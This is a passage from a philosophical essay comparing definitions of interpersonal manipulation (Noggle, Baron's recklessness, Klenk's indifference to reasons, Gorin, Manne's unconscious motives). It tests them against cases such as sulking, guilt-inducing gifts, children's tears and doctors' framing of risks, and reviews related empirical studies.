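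More plausibly, the manipulator risks leaving the target with a faulty mental state, such as excessive fear. Baron's account would then be Noggle's, but requiring only recklessness instead of intent. It would work well for Helen but, like Noggle's, would wrongly excuse people who have no doubts. Werner's racist principal is so sure the student ought to be afraid that he sees no risk that her fear is misplaced, so on the usual definition he is not reckless about it. The father who considers his daughter's guilt fair would be excused for the same reason.

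The risk might instead be that the target will not make up her own mind. On this reading, a reckless manipulator goes ahead although he realises that she may give in without deciding for herself. The principal then cannot defend himself by saying he was certain how afraid his target should be. He knows that his manner discourages her from thinking, and in one version of the story he wants it to. Nor can the father excuse himself by saying that the guilt was fair, if he could see that his daughter was about to cave in and he did not mind. This reading also covers browbeating, since people who give in for the sake of peace may have made no mistake.

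This reading best suits the range of Baron's examples, though her formula fits all three readings. It also preserves part of Noggle's verdict on the sincere racist. Someone who openly states what he takes to be the facts and leaves his listener to weigh them has not manipulated her, even if he spreads groundless fear and is to blame for his error.

Under the Model Penal Code, taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. A doctor with one minute to warn a patient not to combine two drugs may realise that she could be frightening him too much to think, and still be right to take that risk. She is then not reckless, so on Baron's account she is not manipulating him. That seems correct, but it means that deciding whether someone manipulated another person can involve deciding whether the risk was justified.

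Baron also holds that some manipulation is not wrong at all. The two claims can be consistent, because purpose and knowledge do not depend on whether a risk was justifiable. Someone who deliberately manipulates another person for an excellent reason is still manipulating her. It is harder to see how reckless manipulation could be right if every reckless act takes an unjustifiable risk. Baron could avoid this problem by using "reckless" for anyone who disregards a risk he has noticed, whether or not he should have taken it. The doctor would then need some other defence, for instance that she weighed the risk rather than disregarding it, and found no better way.

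### How someone can be reckless without knowing it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the 2014 paper also claims that a manipulator need not be aware of having the relevant intention. This is in some tension with recklessness, which normally implies awareness of a risk.

Dunstan builds a useful case on an example of Noggle's. Hansel and Gretel eat out every Friday and take turns choosing the restaurant. When Gretel picks one that Hansel dislikes, he huffs and complains until she asks him where he would rather go. Dunstan adds a friend, Agatha, who accuses Hansel of being manipulative. Hansel says he was only reacting to the prospect of a bad meal, not trying to change the plan. After talking it over, he concedes that he was playing on Gretel's sympathy and apologises.

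Hansel might have been reckless in the ordinary sense, because he could have been aware of the risk without being aware of his intention. He may never have admitted to himself that he was sulking to get his way, and still have seen that Gretel was wavering out of pity. People often deceive themselves about their motives while seeing clearly enough how others are reacting. This reading is the simplest way to make Baron's claims consistent, and it probably applies to many sulks and guilt trips.

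It does not help if Hansel noticed nothing. Baron could then adopt the looser Massachusetts standard, under which it is enough that an ordinary person would have recognised the risk. But Helen would then count as reckless even when it never occurs to her that Mark is panicking, and recklessness would no longer be distinct from negligence. Baron may not have had the Model Penal Code's definition in mind in 2014. She published two papers on negligence and mens rea in 2019, and her *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2020 lists work in progress on clarifying how recklessness differs from negligence.

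Dunstan's own answer is that nobody manipulates unintentionally, but that people can be unaware of how far their intentions go. The influencer must know that he is trying to influence someone. He need not have thought about leading her astray, as long as he would have believed that his act would do so if he had thought about it. Dunstan also states this condition as what the influencer *should* have believed, given his other beliefs. The first version differs from the second because it tells us something about Hansel's state of mind at the time, namely what he would have realised if he had stopped to think. The second holds him to a standard that he failed to meet, which sounds like negligence.

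Baron's earlier paper suggests a better answer. Two people might both fail to notice that they are wearing someone down, one because he has been up all night with a sick child, the other because he has never regarded anyone's reluctance as more than an obstacle. The second man's failure to notice is part of his readiness to steer people, and he deserves much the same criticism as someone who sees the risk and ignores it. On this view, a habitual manipulator can be reckless in an extended sense, while a considerate person who makes the same oversight is only negligent.

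A drawback of combining the two papers this way is that whether an act was manipulative would sometimes depend on what the person is generally like. But people do reason like this. They excuse a friend's thoughtless remark as tiredness, but take the same remark from a notorious schemer as another attempt to manipulate. The philosopher Kate Manne goes further than Baron and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

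### Coercion and unwelcome arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that not every excess in influencing others is manipulation. Coercion is such an excess, and so is persisting with rational arguments when the other person has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she does not want to hear them. Neither seems to be manipulation.

Part of the reply is that Baron's 2003 paper was about the trait, while the encyclopedia suggested using the vice to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. An Aristotelian also doesn't need every excess in one area of life to be the same vice. Aristotle himself describes two ways of being too agreeable. The obsequious person wants only to please, while the flatterer wants to get something out of it. Bullying, pestering and manipulativeness could likewise be separate ways of going too far in influencing others.

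Baron's wording also helps with the example of unwelcome arguments. Her manipulative person is too ready to "orchestrate things", and someone who repeats his reasons to a woman's face is being a pest, not orchestrating anything. If he realises that she has stopped listening and will soon agree just to be rid of him, and he keeps going for that reason, he is browbeating her rather than relying on his arguments to persuade her. Calling him manipulative then no longer seems odd. The example works as an objection only while he still hopes to convince her.

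Coercion is a harder case. A robber with a knife aims to get his victim to do what he wants and doesn't care at all whether the victim decides for himself, so he satisfies aim plus recklessness on any reading. Baron can answer that her formula describes only the mens rea of manipulation. Many criminal offences share a state of mind and differ in what the offender does. Someone who is reckless about injuring others may be guilty of one crime if he drives a car and another if he fires a gun. The robber and the manipulator may likewise have similar states of mind, but the robber makes a threat, while the manipulator uses deceit, emotional display or lesser kinds of pressure.

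This is a good answer, but Baron's account of manipulators' state of mind then needs a separate account of their methods. If those methods are as varied as she believes, the account of methods may be only a list. The encyclopedia suggests combining her insights with a more specific description of the influence, and it mentions Michael Klenk's proposal that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the target.

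## The view that manipulation is indifference to the other person's reasons

Some people manipulate others with good arguments. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, uses such people as counterexamples to what he takes to be the dominant view of manipulation, that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. He finds versions of this view in several writers, including Baron. For each of several readings of it, he describes a manipulator who doesn't fit.

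Manipulation need not bypass a person's reasoning. A candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. He plausibly manipulates them, but his plan works only because they can infer from what he says that he is like them.

It is harder to rule out the idea that manipulation must subvert the target's reasoning. A manipulator may stir up a fear or a compulsion that stops the target thinking straight, but he may also leave her ability to think as it was. Gorin imagines a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a patient of ninety, and who wants her to turn it down without feeling hurt. He tells her, truthfully, that ten per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that ninety per cent do, and she decides it is too risky. He has only exploited a weakness that people already have. Some manipulators don't need a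 weakness of this kind. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. James brings him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself.

Someone might reply that Jacques reasoned well from a bad premise, and that James subverted his reason by leading him to do something he had no good reason to do. Gorin answers by starting from Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so that a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one. Gorin points out that people who care only about what works will also use good reasons whenever those work best.

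In his example, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure she will believe it, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she read his journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

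This is a good objection to any view on which the target's reasoning has to go wrong. It is less effective against Noggle, whom Gorin also has in mind, because the man wants his friend to trust him more than he knows he deserves, so by his own standards he is leading her astray about himself. The politician who argues well for protecting the environment but does not care about it is a better counterexample to Noggle. She needs the voters to believe only that the environment deserves protection, which is true. If she manipulates them, she does so without trying to make them believe anything false, provided they are voting for the policy and not for her sincerity.

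In a 2018 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin proposes that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would differ if the temperature did. An honest adviser tracks her friend's reasons similarly, because she would have given different advice if the facts had pointed the other way. The man with the planned lie would have given whatever advice made his friend trust him.

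The encyclopedia objects that there are many kinds of reasons, and that the proposal is hard to assess until we know which kind matters. James's arguments, for example, may have tracked the reasons for and against believing in God very well, but he paid no attention to whether Jacques had reason to die. Jongepier and Klenk report that Gorin has also distinguished four types of norm that manipulators may violate. One requires an influencer to be motivated by the other person's reasonable ends, which James was not.

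### A missing purpose instead of a bad one

Michael Klenk also thinks that manipulators care about what works, but he does not require non-manipulative influencers to care about the target's ends. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at a particular goal, such as getting someone to sign a contract, through means that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to the target. A persuader, by contrast, tries to show people why they have reason to do what he wants.

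A person can reveal reasons without arguing. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says that revealing reasons includes anything that helps a person respond to the reasons she has, and he mentions pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion. If a man lets his alarm show so that his sister will grasp how dangerous her plan is, he isn't necessarily manipulating her.

Noggle defines manipulation by the presence of a bad intention, and Klenk by the absence of a good one. Klenk observes that fraudsters hardly ever deceive people for the sake of deceiving them, because they care about the money. He can likewise leave open whether the father who made his daughter feel guilty about her holiday meant her to feel too guilty. If the father used guilt because it works on her, and not to show her anything about the trip, he manipulated her, even if he sincerely considered the guilt fair. The racist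 principal who condescends to a student to cow her is also a manipulator. But Klenk agrees with Noggle that a racist who describes imaginary dangers because he thinks his listener ought to know about them is not manipulating anyone.

Accidental influence still doesn't count as manipulation, even if it does little to reveal reasons to the person affected. The handsome stranger who makes passers-by envious isn't trying to affect them, so he hasn't chosen a means of doing it. Klenk's example of purposeful influence is someone who shouts "Hold the door!" because he wants another person to hold it. Klenk understands purpose as function, so designs and automated systems can have purposes too, but when one person influences another, the purpose will usually be an intention. His account of manipulation between people therefore generally requires an intention to affect the target, but not an intention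 to affect her badly.

Klenk considers a rival view, closer to Gorin's, on which people manipulate when they don't care whether the change they bring about is reasonable for the target. He rejects it because it would condemn too much. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine would count as manipulative if he didn't care about the ends of everyone who walks past. This objection seems right, but the marketer may also count as manipulative under Klenk's own condition. If the marketer described the benefits only because such posters sell medicine, revealing reasons was not his purpose.

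### Several reasons for choosing one photograph

A fundraiser for a famine charity might put a photograph of a thin, crying child on an appeal after it brought in more money than any other picture in a trial mailing. If that is her only reason for using it, then on Klenk's view she is manipulating the donors, even though the picture is accurate and the money is badly needed. If she chose it instead because people who have read only the statistics don't realise what hunger does to a three-year-old, then on Klenk's view she is not manipulating anyone, although the same photograph moves people just as much. For Noggle, it would matter whether she considered their pity excessive, and she doesn't have to think so in either case.

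Many fundraisers would have both reasons. A fundraiser might reject every picture that would mislead people about the famine, then use whichever of the rest raises the most money. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice of means. Here that aim determined which pictures she considered, but she chose among them by revenue. It seems sensible to say she is not manipulating anyone, because she would give up the money rather than mislead people. The marketer could defend himself in the same way. If this defence were not enough, much honest fundraising and advertising would be manipulation.

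The influencer might also reuse last year's picture because she is in a hurry and already has the file. She is still trying to get donations, and she didn't choose the picture to reveal reasons, so she meets both of Klenk's conditions as stated. Yet hardly anyone would call this manipulation. Klenk also describes manipulators as people who select whatever works best, which she did not do. His definition would be more accurate if it required manipulators to choose means because those means work.

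Finally, suppose that she uses the photograph to show people what the famine is like, but the photographer staged it without telling her. The verdict depends on which version of the view we use. Klenk's earlier paper has two tests, and a manipulator is someone who fails at least one of them:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen another.
- Whatever method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons to the target.

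The fundraiser fails both, because the picture reveals nothing about the famine and she used it. But her only mistake was to trust the photographer. The 2024 version gives the better answer, because her wish to reveal reasons explains her choice of picture.

The later version also handles a case from the earlier paper better. Someone can influence Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical character in *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock, and he adds the second test to allow for this. The test does not seem to help, because every method available to the sender reveals reasons, so the sender passes it too. Asking why he sent the proofs works better. If he wanted only to get his way, he was indifferent to Spock's reasons even though he could not avoid revealing them.

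### Careful schemers, smart clothes and dance music

Klenk has called manipulation negligent, careless and, more recently, indifferent. He gave up "careless" because it suggested laziness, while a typical manipulator may plan everything in detail. Neither Iago nor the man who set his rival rambling about chemistry was careless. Klenk replies that what matters is whether manipulators choose their means in order to reveal reasons, not how carefully they choose them. This reply is convincing and applies to all three labels. Klenk also moved from asking what the influencer would have done to asking why she did what she did, which is a bigger change than any of the new names.

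Smart clothes are more of a problem for Klenk's view. A woman wears a suit to an interview because interviewers prefer people in suits. The suit might show that she understands the conventions of the office and takes the job seriously, which are modest reasons to hire her. But on Klenk's view it matters whether she wore it to show the interviewers those reasons, and she may have thought only that it would help.

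Klenk doesn't discuss interviews, but he has a general reply to cases of this sort. He says that an act either is manipulation or isn't, and that whether it is wrong depends on whether the context calls for persuasion. Lovers, he says, may manipulate each other legitimately. A man who laughs too hard at a woman's jokes because he hopes for a second date would then be manipulating her, but usually he would be doing nothing wrong. The same could be true of the woman in the suit.

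That is consistent, but it makes the word less useful. If the suit and Irving's guilt trip are both manipulation, Tonya can't explain her complaint just by saying that Irving manipulated her. She must add that he owed her reasons. Jongepier and Klenk mention another option, that indifferent influence is not manipulation where no norm of care applies. The suit and the flirting would then not be manipulation. However, we would have to know what people owe one another before we could say whether they had manipulated anyone.

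Music raises a different difficulty for Klenk's definition. A host puts on a dance record to get his guests onto the floor. Later he plays the song from a friend's wedding, just before asking that friend for a loan. Only the second seems manipulative. Klenk could say that the dance record reveals a reason to dance, since people can respond to reasons through feeling as well as argument, whereas nostalgia is no reason to lend money. But the host may have picked both records only because they would work. If so, Klenk's definition applies to both and misses the difference most people would notice, which is whether the feeling is relevant to what the host wants the person to do.

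Klenk also claims that his view explains pressure better than Noggle's does. In one of his examples, a man who cooks horribly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. She can give in without making a mistake. Klenk would say that her husband simply used what works. But the threat works by giving her a reason to eat, and he needs her to see that reason. A robber's threat works the same way, and Klenk uses this fact to distinguish coercion from manipulation. He says that coercers care about reasons because their threats depend on them.

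It is difficult for Klenk to count the husband as a manipulator without also counting the robber. If needing the target to see a reason is enough to avoid manipulating her, then neither the husband nor the politician whose good arguments win votes is a manipulator. If one must want to reveal reasons for its own sake, then the robber is a manipulator too. Like Baron, whose formula also applied to the robber, Klenk seems to need a separate account of what makes a threat coercive.

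### Negligence and recklessness compared

Jongepier and Klenk present Baron's recklessness as similar to Klenk's negligence. In both cases, the manipulator pursues an aim in a faulty way, but the faults differ. Baron's manipulator disregards a risk that, on the usual legal definition of recklessness, he has noticed. Klenk's manipulator chooses a method for some reason other than showing the target her reasons. He can do this when there is no risk, or when he is unaware of one.

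Klenk uses "negligence" as a term of art that differs from the legal sense. A man who frightens his brother on purpose because it works is negligent in Klenk's sense, even though he is more than negligent in law.

The difference affects whether we should say that Helen manipulates her brother Mark when they talk about selling the house. Suppose she tells him about the ruined neighbour because the story once got a cousin to sign something similar, and it never occurs to her that Mark might panic. She is not reckless, so she is not manipulating him by Baron's formula, but she is by Klenk's definition.

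Now suppose Helen tells Mark the story because it shows what can happen to people who keep a house they can't afford. She realises he may panic, but goes ahead because she thinks he ought to know. Baron could call this reckless, at least if the conversation could have waited until morning. On Klenk's view, she is not manipulating him, because she chose the story to reveal a reason. So a person can be reckless without being negligent in Klenk's sense, and the other way round.

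Klenk's answer seems better in the second case. Helen may be insensitive, but she is trying to inform her brother. If she kept mentioning the neighbour as Mark grew more frightened, it would become harder to believe that she was still trying to inform him, and Klenk could then say that she had started to manipulate him. It is less clear who is right in the first case. Helen does treat her brother as someone to work on, which is a large part of what people resent in manipulators. But it is harder to blame her as much as a reckless person, who has noticed a warning and ignored it, because she noticed nothing.

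## Whether people can manipulate without knowing it

People can be wrong about what they are trying to do. Kate Manne discusses this possibility in her 2014 chapter *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*. In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a woman called Joan thinks her relatives pay her too little attention. She gives them extravagant gifts, which make them feel guilty. It seems plausible that she is trying to make them feel guilty but has no conscious intention of doing so. If so, she is manipulating them without knowing it.

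### Motives that people do not see

Joan may be trying to make her relatives feel guilty even if she has never once thought "this will make them sorry". Suppose that a nephew is delighted with his new watch and thanks her warmly, but still doesn't visit. If this hurts Joan, and she sends him something even more expensive next time, she wanted more than his delight. Suppose also that the niece who comes every Sunday gets a box of chocolates. This pattern is good evidence that the guilt is an aim and not just a side effect of Joan's generosity. People similarly conclude that a man is avoiding a call to his mother if he always remembers an urgent job when it is time to ring her.

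Joan can sincerely reply that she loves giving presents, and that may well be true. But people often act from several motives at once and notice the flattering ones more easily. Her relatives, who have watched her for years, may understand her better than she does, so her denial doesn't settle what she was trying to do. If an intent requirement counted only the intentions that people admit to themselves, it would most easily excuse those who know themselves least.

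This argument still requires manipulators to have intentions, but not to be aware of them. In her 2012 draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne writes that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional. She calls this "a fairly innocuous assumption" because she thinks intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person herself. But acting without deliberating is different from being unaware of what one intends. An experienced driver changes gear without deliberating but would readily agree that she meant to, whereas Joan would be indignant at the suggestion that she meant to make anyone feel guilty.

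The draft concerns a different sort of manipulator, such as the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness and knows what she is doing. Manne suggests that manipulative actions express a view of other people as playthings. That doesn't fit Joan well, since she presumably wants her relatives' company because they matter to her. She better fits another description in the draft, that manipulative actions may be attempts to influence or control people that somehow go too far.

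Manne makes the stronger claim that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Suppose Joan hears about the family's complaints and resolves to stop making anyone feel bad. She writes in a note with her next parcel that nobody needs to thank her and that she knows how busy they all are. She means to take the pressure off, but her nephew reads the note and feels worse than ever.

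Perhaps her old motive guided her choice of words. In that case, an unconscious intention overrode her conscious one, and the note is a guilt trip despite her resolution. Or perhaps she had really changed and just writes notes badly. If writing badly were enough for manipulation, we would have to suspect every clumsy act of kindness. Manne's stronger claim therefore seems right only where a contrary motive still influences the person. The nephew can't tell from a single note whether one does, so he has a reason to wait before accusing her.

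### The reply that Joan does not manipulate

Philosophers who think that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan's behaviour is manipulative and call it "needy" or "overbearing" instead. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle writes that manipulation involves "a certain kind of insincere, conniving intention", and Joan doesn't seem to be conniving. His objection to prohibiting what people can't tell they are doing might also seem to apply to her behaviour.

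But Noggle claims only that people are always "in a position to know" whether they are manipulating, and someone can be in a position to know something she has not yet admitted to herself. He also advises people to examine their own intentions, which would be odd if everyone's intentions were already plain to them. If Joan took this advice and asked herself why the niece gets only chocolates, she might be ashamed of the answer and stop. A rule against manipulation can guide someone like her, although she will take longer to see that it applies.

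Noggle has another reason not to count Joan as a manipulator. On his definition, moving people towards feelings one considers appropriate is not manipulation. Joan believes her relatives neglect her, so she presumably believes they ought to feel guilty. By that reasoning, she would not be manipulating them even if she had planned to make them feel guilty. The example therefore raises two questions: whether Joan knows what she is aiming at, and whether she thinks the guilt is deserved.

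To separate them, suppose Joan would admit, if a friend asked, that her nephew has a new baby and two jobs and visits as often as anyone could expect. She sends the watch anyway. Now she is trying to make him feel guilt that she herself considers undeserved, so she fits Noggle's definition unless it requires her to recognise her aim. It would be strange if it did. Another aunt might send the same watch from the same motive, and make her nephew feel just as guilty, but be honest with herself about why. She would count as a manipulator, while Joan would not, only because Joan had deceived herself.

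A defender of Noggle could reply that lying works the same way. A salesman who has talked himself into believing in a useless product isn't lying when he praises it, while a colleague who knows it is useless is. But lying depends on what the speaker believes, and the salesman's belief has changed. Joan still has the same aim, though she is no longer aware of it, and it still explains what she buys and for whom.

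### Children and patients

Noggle's treatment of sulking also depends on what the sulker thinks is fair. Hansel sulks about the restaurant although he knows it is Gretel's turn to choose. Noggle says much of children's sulking is different, because a child may sincerely believe that his own pains and projects matter more than other people's. Such a child is selfish, and Noggle thinks the right response is to try to awaken his sympathy.

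Other children are not covered by the definition because they are too young to have the intentions it requires. A three-year-old who has fallen over may look round to see whether anyone is watching before he starts to cry. He has some idea that crying brings his mother, but he probably doesn't know how much concern a grazed knee deserves, so he can hardly be trying to make her more concerned than she should be.

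According to the encyclopedia, it is counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children can't act manipulatively, even if their age makes them less blameworthy. This seems right. Parents describe a small child's tears as manipulative, often fondly, and they are talking about what the tears are for, not necessarily accusing the child of anything.

Baron's formula fits the boy only in part. He has an aim, but recklessness normally involves noticing a risk, and he is unlikely to have noticed that his mother might give in without making up her own mind. Klenk requires less, so that the boy is manipulating her if he cries because crying works and not to show her that he is hurt. On this view people can begin to manipulate at a very early age. That is less surprising given the encyclopedia's explanation that children use such tactics because they often have no other way, or no equally effective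 way, to get what they want, though some readers will think it too early.

Similar doubts arise about adults who manipulate out of habit. *Mental manipulation*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who writes that some patients with personality disorders manipulate consistently and frequently, and that this behaviour is "a part of the very disorder itself". The article reports that the psychologist Marsha Linehan, by contrast, thinks that what looks like manipulation in patients with borderline personality disorder is often an unthinking expression of intense pain, and not deliberate enough to be truly manipulative.

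Bowers and Linehan may both be right, about different patients. Suppose a woman on a ward cries out whenever a nurse is about to leave, and the nurse stays. The patient may have worked out that crying out makes the nurse stay. She may be terrified of being alone and have no thought of the effect on the nurse. Or she may have fallen into the habit because crying out has kept people in the room before, although she isn't trying to keep anyone there. If the story about Skinner is true, his students' attention explains why he ended up in the hallway, but he wasn't walking there to get it.

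This last possibility complicates the argument about Joan. If rewards can shape behaviour without giving anyone an aim, guilty visits may merely have trained her to send bigger presents. One way to tell is to see what she does when the presents stop bringing visits. If she has an aim, she would probably try another method, such as mentioning her health, but if she has only a habit, she is more likely to keep sending presents.

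Klenk understands purpose as function, so he might count even the patient's trained cry as purposeful. It seems better not to call the cry manipulation if she isn't pursuing anything by it, and the word can affect how people treat her. If a nurse thinks a patient is manipulating her rather than in pain, she has a reason to walk away instead of staying. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether a patient is manipulating. Bowers says that manipulation by prisoners can be a normal response to losing their freedom and a quiet way of fighting back; a prisoner who manipulates in order to fight back does have an aim.

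### The same words with and without a purpose

Gorin's doctor quoted the death rate to put his patient off a treatment. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate instead. Even a doctor who gives both figures has to put one first. Some defenders of nudges argue that, because a doctor has to frame the decision somehow, she doesn't manipulate anyone by choosing the frame deliberately.

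The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes, to make him late. Jones was bound to bump into somebody, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, people are always subject to some unintended nonrational influences, but that alone doesn't make it legitimate to use such influences on purpose.

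This analogy is not quite fair to the defender of nudges, because Jones presumably bumps his rival harder than he would have by accident, while the doctor's sentence is the same whether or not she chose it for its effect. A small change to the story removes this difference. Suppose the train lurches and Jones must step left or right to keep his balance. He steps left because that will send his rival out of the door. A clumsy man might have made the same movement without thinking. We would say that Jones pushed his rival off the train and that the clumsy man stumbled into him. So a person's intention can affect what he has done even if the movement and the result are the same.

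Whether this is manipulation depends on the intention, though. If Jones had stepped to the right to avoid an old woman with a stick, he would also have made deliberate use of the lurch, and nobody would object. A doctor might choose the survival rate because the word "die" frightens some of her patients so much that they stop listening, and she wants them to understand the odds. A surgeon might choose the same figure only to fill his operating list. Both had to frame the decision somehow, and both chose the frame on purpose, but only the surgeon seems to be manipulating his patients.

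The defender of nudges is right that if the survival rate makes a patient too optimistic, it does so whether her doctor chose it for that purpose or read it off a form. A hospital that wants its patients to decide well should worry about the wording in both cases, and might ask its doctors to give the mortality rate too. The doctor's intention matters to a separate complaint, that somebody exploited the patient's reaction to get her consent. A patient can't make that complaint if her doctor was only reading from a form.

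### What ordinary speakers seem to require

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about Joan rely on what people would call manipulation. An obvious test is to describe the same influence to two groups, tell only one that the influencer intended it, and ask both whether the target was manipulated. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. A 2025 research agenda, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists as an open question how people in fact distinguish between forms of influence.

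Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, varied a manipulator's intentions. In their study, 78 American adults read about a government that destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores. Industrial workers in the hungry country then raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version the government had planned the raid, and in the other it had caused the shortage by accident. Participants had no reason to think the workers knew about any plan, yet they agreed less strongly that the workers should be blamed when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35) than when the shortage was an accident (5.32).

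These two governments differ in several ways, since one wants revenge and is delighted by the result, while the other feels terrible. In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always intended the workers to raid a particular village. In one version they did, and in the other they raided a village on the opposite side of the country. The workers' average blame rating was 3.89 when they raided the intended village and 4.27 when they raided the other one. The difference is small, but a nastier government can't explain it, and participants blamed the government about equally in both versions. A third study traced the effect to people's impression that the government was controlling the workers.

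Phillips and Shaw measured how much people blame the manipulated agent. They did not ask whether the workers had been "manipulated", so their results don't show whether ordinary speakers require intent before they use the word. Noggle might say that a government that starves its workers into a raid is maneuvering them rather than manipulating them. In a footnote he suggests "maneuvering" for cases in which someone changes another person's circumstances and not her state of mind, and he compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

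The results bear more directly on the debate about free will. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes R. R. Waller's view that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else intended them to do it and intervened to bring it about. Waller adds that the person must not have arranged the intervention, so a thief can't escape blame by hiring someone to make him steal. Her view fits the second study, in which the government intended a raid on one village and not on the other. But someone could accept her view without knowing how to judge Joan's case.

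Other researchers have asked people about manipulation by name, but without varying whether the influencer intended anything. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) had 164 people in the UK rate 42 techniques for influencing someone in conversation. Participants saw the manipulative and coercive techniques as more overt and the persuasive ones as more covert, although the researchers had predicted that people would regard a technique as manipulative or coercive if it hid the speaker's intentions. This counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence. The study doesn't help with Joan, because all the techniques were ways of trying to influence someone.

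Dekker's (2024) master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, which Klenk co-supervised, comes closer to testing Klenk's own view. Dekker showed 100 Dutch respondents an invented energy-saving campaign, some versions of which gave no reasons for its goal. Leaving out the reasons made the campaigners seem more indifferent, but it did not make the campaign seem more manipulative. Respondents who thought the campaigners indifferent tended to find the campaign manipulative, but this correlation may arise because people who dislike a campaign judge it badly in both respects. The experimental result counts slightly against Klenk's view, though the sample was small and unusually well educated.

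Some indirect evidence suggests that people look for a purpose when they judge whether someone is manipulative. In *The honesty behind tears* (2025), participants rated people with and without tears, in contexts designed to seem manipulative or not. Tears raised the average "manipulative" rating from 3.99 to 4.44 in the manipulative contexts, but only from 3.40 to 3.58 in the others. Perhaps people are more suspicious of tears when they can see what someone might gain by crying. However, these ratings don't show whether participants thought the person was knowingly manipulative, since someone can seem manipulative without seeming to know what she is doing.

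Studies of "unconscious manipulation" are less relevant here than they may sound. In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 respondents described times when they suspected that someone had influenced them without their awareness. The study was about the target's awareness, whereas Joan is unaware of her own motive.

### Where the accounts part

The table applies four accounts to five of these cases. Noggle himself gives the verdicts on the two sulkers in his column, and Manne herself gives the verdict on Joan. The other verdicts are what each account seems to imply.

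| Case | Noggle (1996): intent to lead astray | Manne: intent, perhaps unrecognised | Baron: an aim pursued recklessly | Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansel sulks to get his way, knowing that it is Gretel's turn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child sulks for attention that he thinks he is owed | No | Yes, if he is trying to get attention by sulking | Only if he sees that he may be wearing his parents down | Yes, if he sulks because it works |
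| Joan sends lavish gifts without admitting why | No, if she thinks the guilt is deserved | Yes | Yes, if she has noticed the pressure and disregards it | Yes, unless she is trying to show her relatives that they neglect her |
| A surgeon quotes the survival rate because it gets patients to agree | Only if he thinks it will mislead them | Yes, if this goes too far | Yes, if he disregards the risk that the wording will decide for them | Yes |
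| A doctor quotes the survival rate because it is on the form, and has no wish to steer anyone | No | No | No | No |

All four accounts require the influencer to have an aim, so the doctor with the form isn't a manipulator under any of them. They differ in how much more they require.

The disagreement about Joan and the sulking child is mostly about the concept of manipulation. Noggle and Manne could agree that Joan is less to blame than a cold schemer, that she ought to stop, and that the child deserves very little blame, and still disagree about whether Joan or the child manipulates anyone. There seems to be no reason we can't say that a child manipulates his parents and excuse him because of his age, as we can when he breaks a window. People who hear "manipulative" as an accusation will still be reluctant to apply it to a small child.

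Baron's distinction between recklessness and negligence is more closely connected with blame, because categories borrowed from criminal law tend to sort people by how much they deserve criticism. If the surgeon had an excellent reason to get a quick decision, Baron might say that he was not reckless and so did not manipulate his patient, while Klenk could say that he did manipulate her and was right to do so.

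Noggle's argument that people must be able to tell when they are manipulating is also best understood as an argument about blame. It may show that nobody should condemn Joan for manipulation she couldn't have recognised, but it doesn't show that she didn't manipulate anyone.

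## Whether the word "manipulation" already condemns

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who says that one person manipulated another is thereby saying that the act was wrong. The word is a criticism in some uses but not in others. Parents who fondly call a toddler manipulative are not condemning him, but a woman who calls her husband manipulative almost certainly is. Barnhill notes that a violinist can manipulate her violin without anyone hearing a criticism, although Barnhill's other example, a government that manipulates its currency, does sound like an accusation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues even use "manipulation" of people more or less as a synonym for "influence".

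In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne suggests that "manipulation" is a thick term, like "kindness", which evaluates as well as describes, and that "benign manipulation" at least sounds odd. She therefore uses the word for something that always counts to some extent against an act, though she adds that this matters little. She also suspects that the evaluation helps to determine which acts the word applies to. People may call an attempt to influence someone manipulative because it somehow goes too far. If so, philosophers may never find a satisfying analysis, presumably because nobody can say how far is too far without making a value judgement.

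However, "benign" can mean either "not meant to harm" or "morally innocent", and "benign manipulation" sounds odd only in the second sense. Manne's own subject is benign manipulation in the first sense, since the heroine of *Amélie* wants only good for most of her targets. Manne also allows that manipulating people for their own good can be justified as a last resort, so she doesn't think calling an act "manipulation" settles whether it was wrong on balance.

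### Definitions that contain a verdict and definitions that explain one

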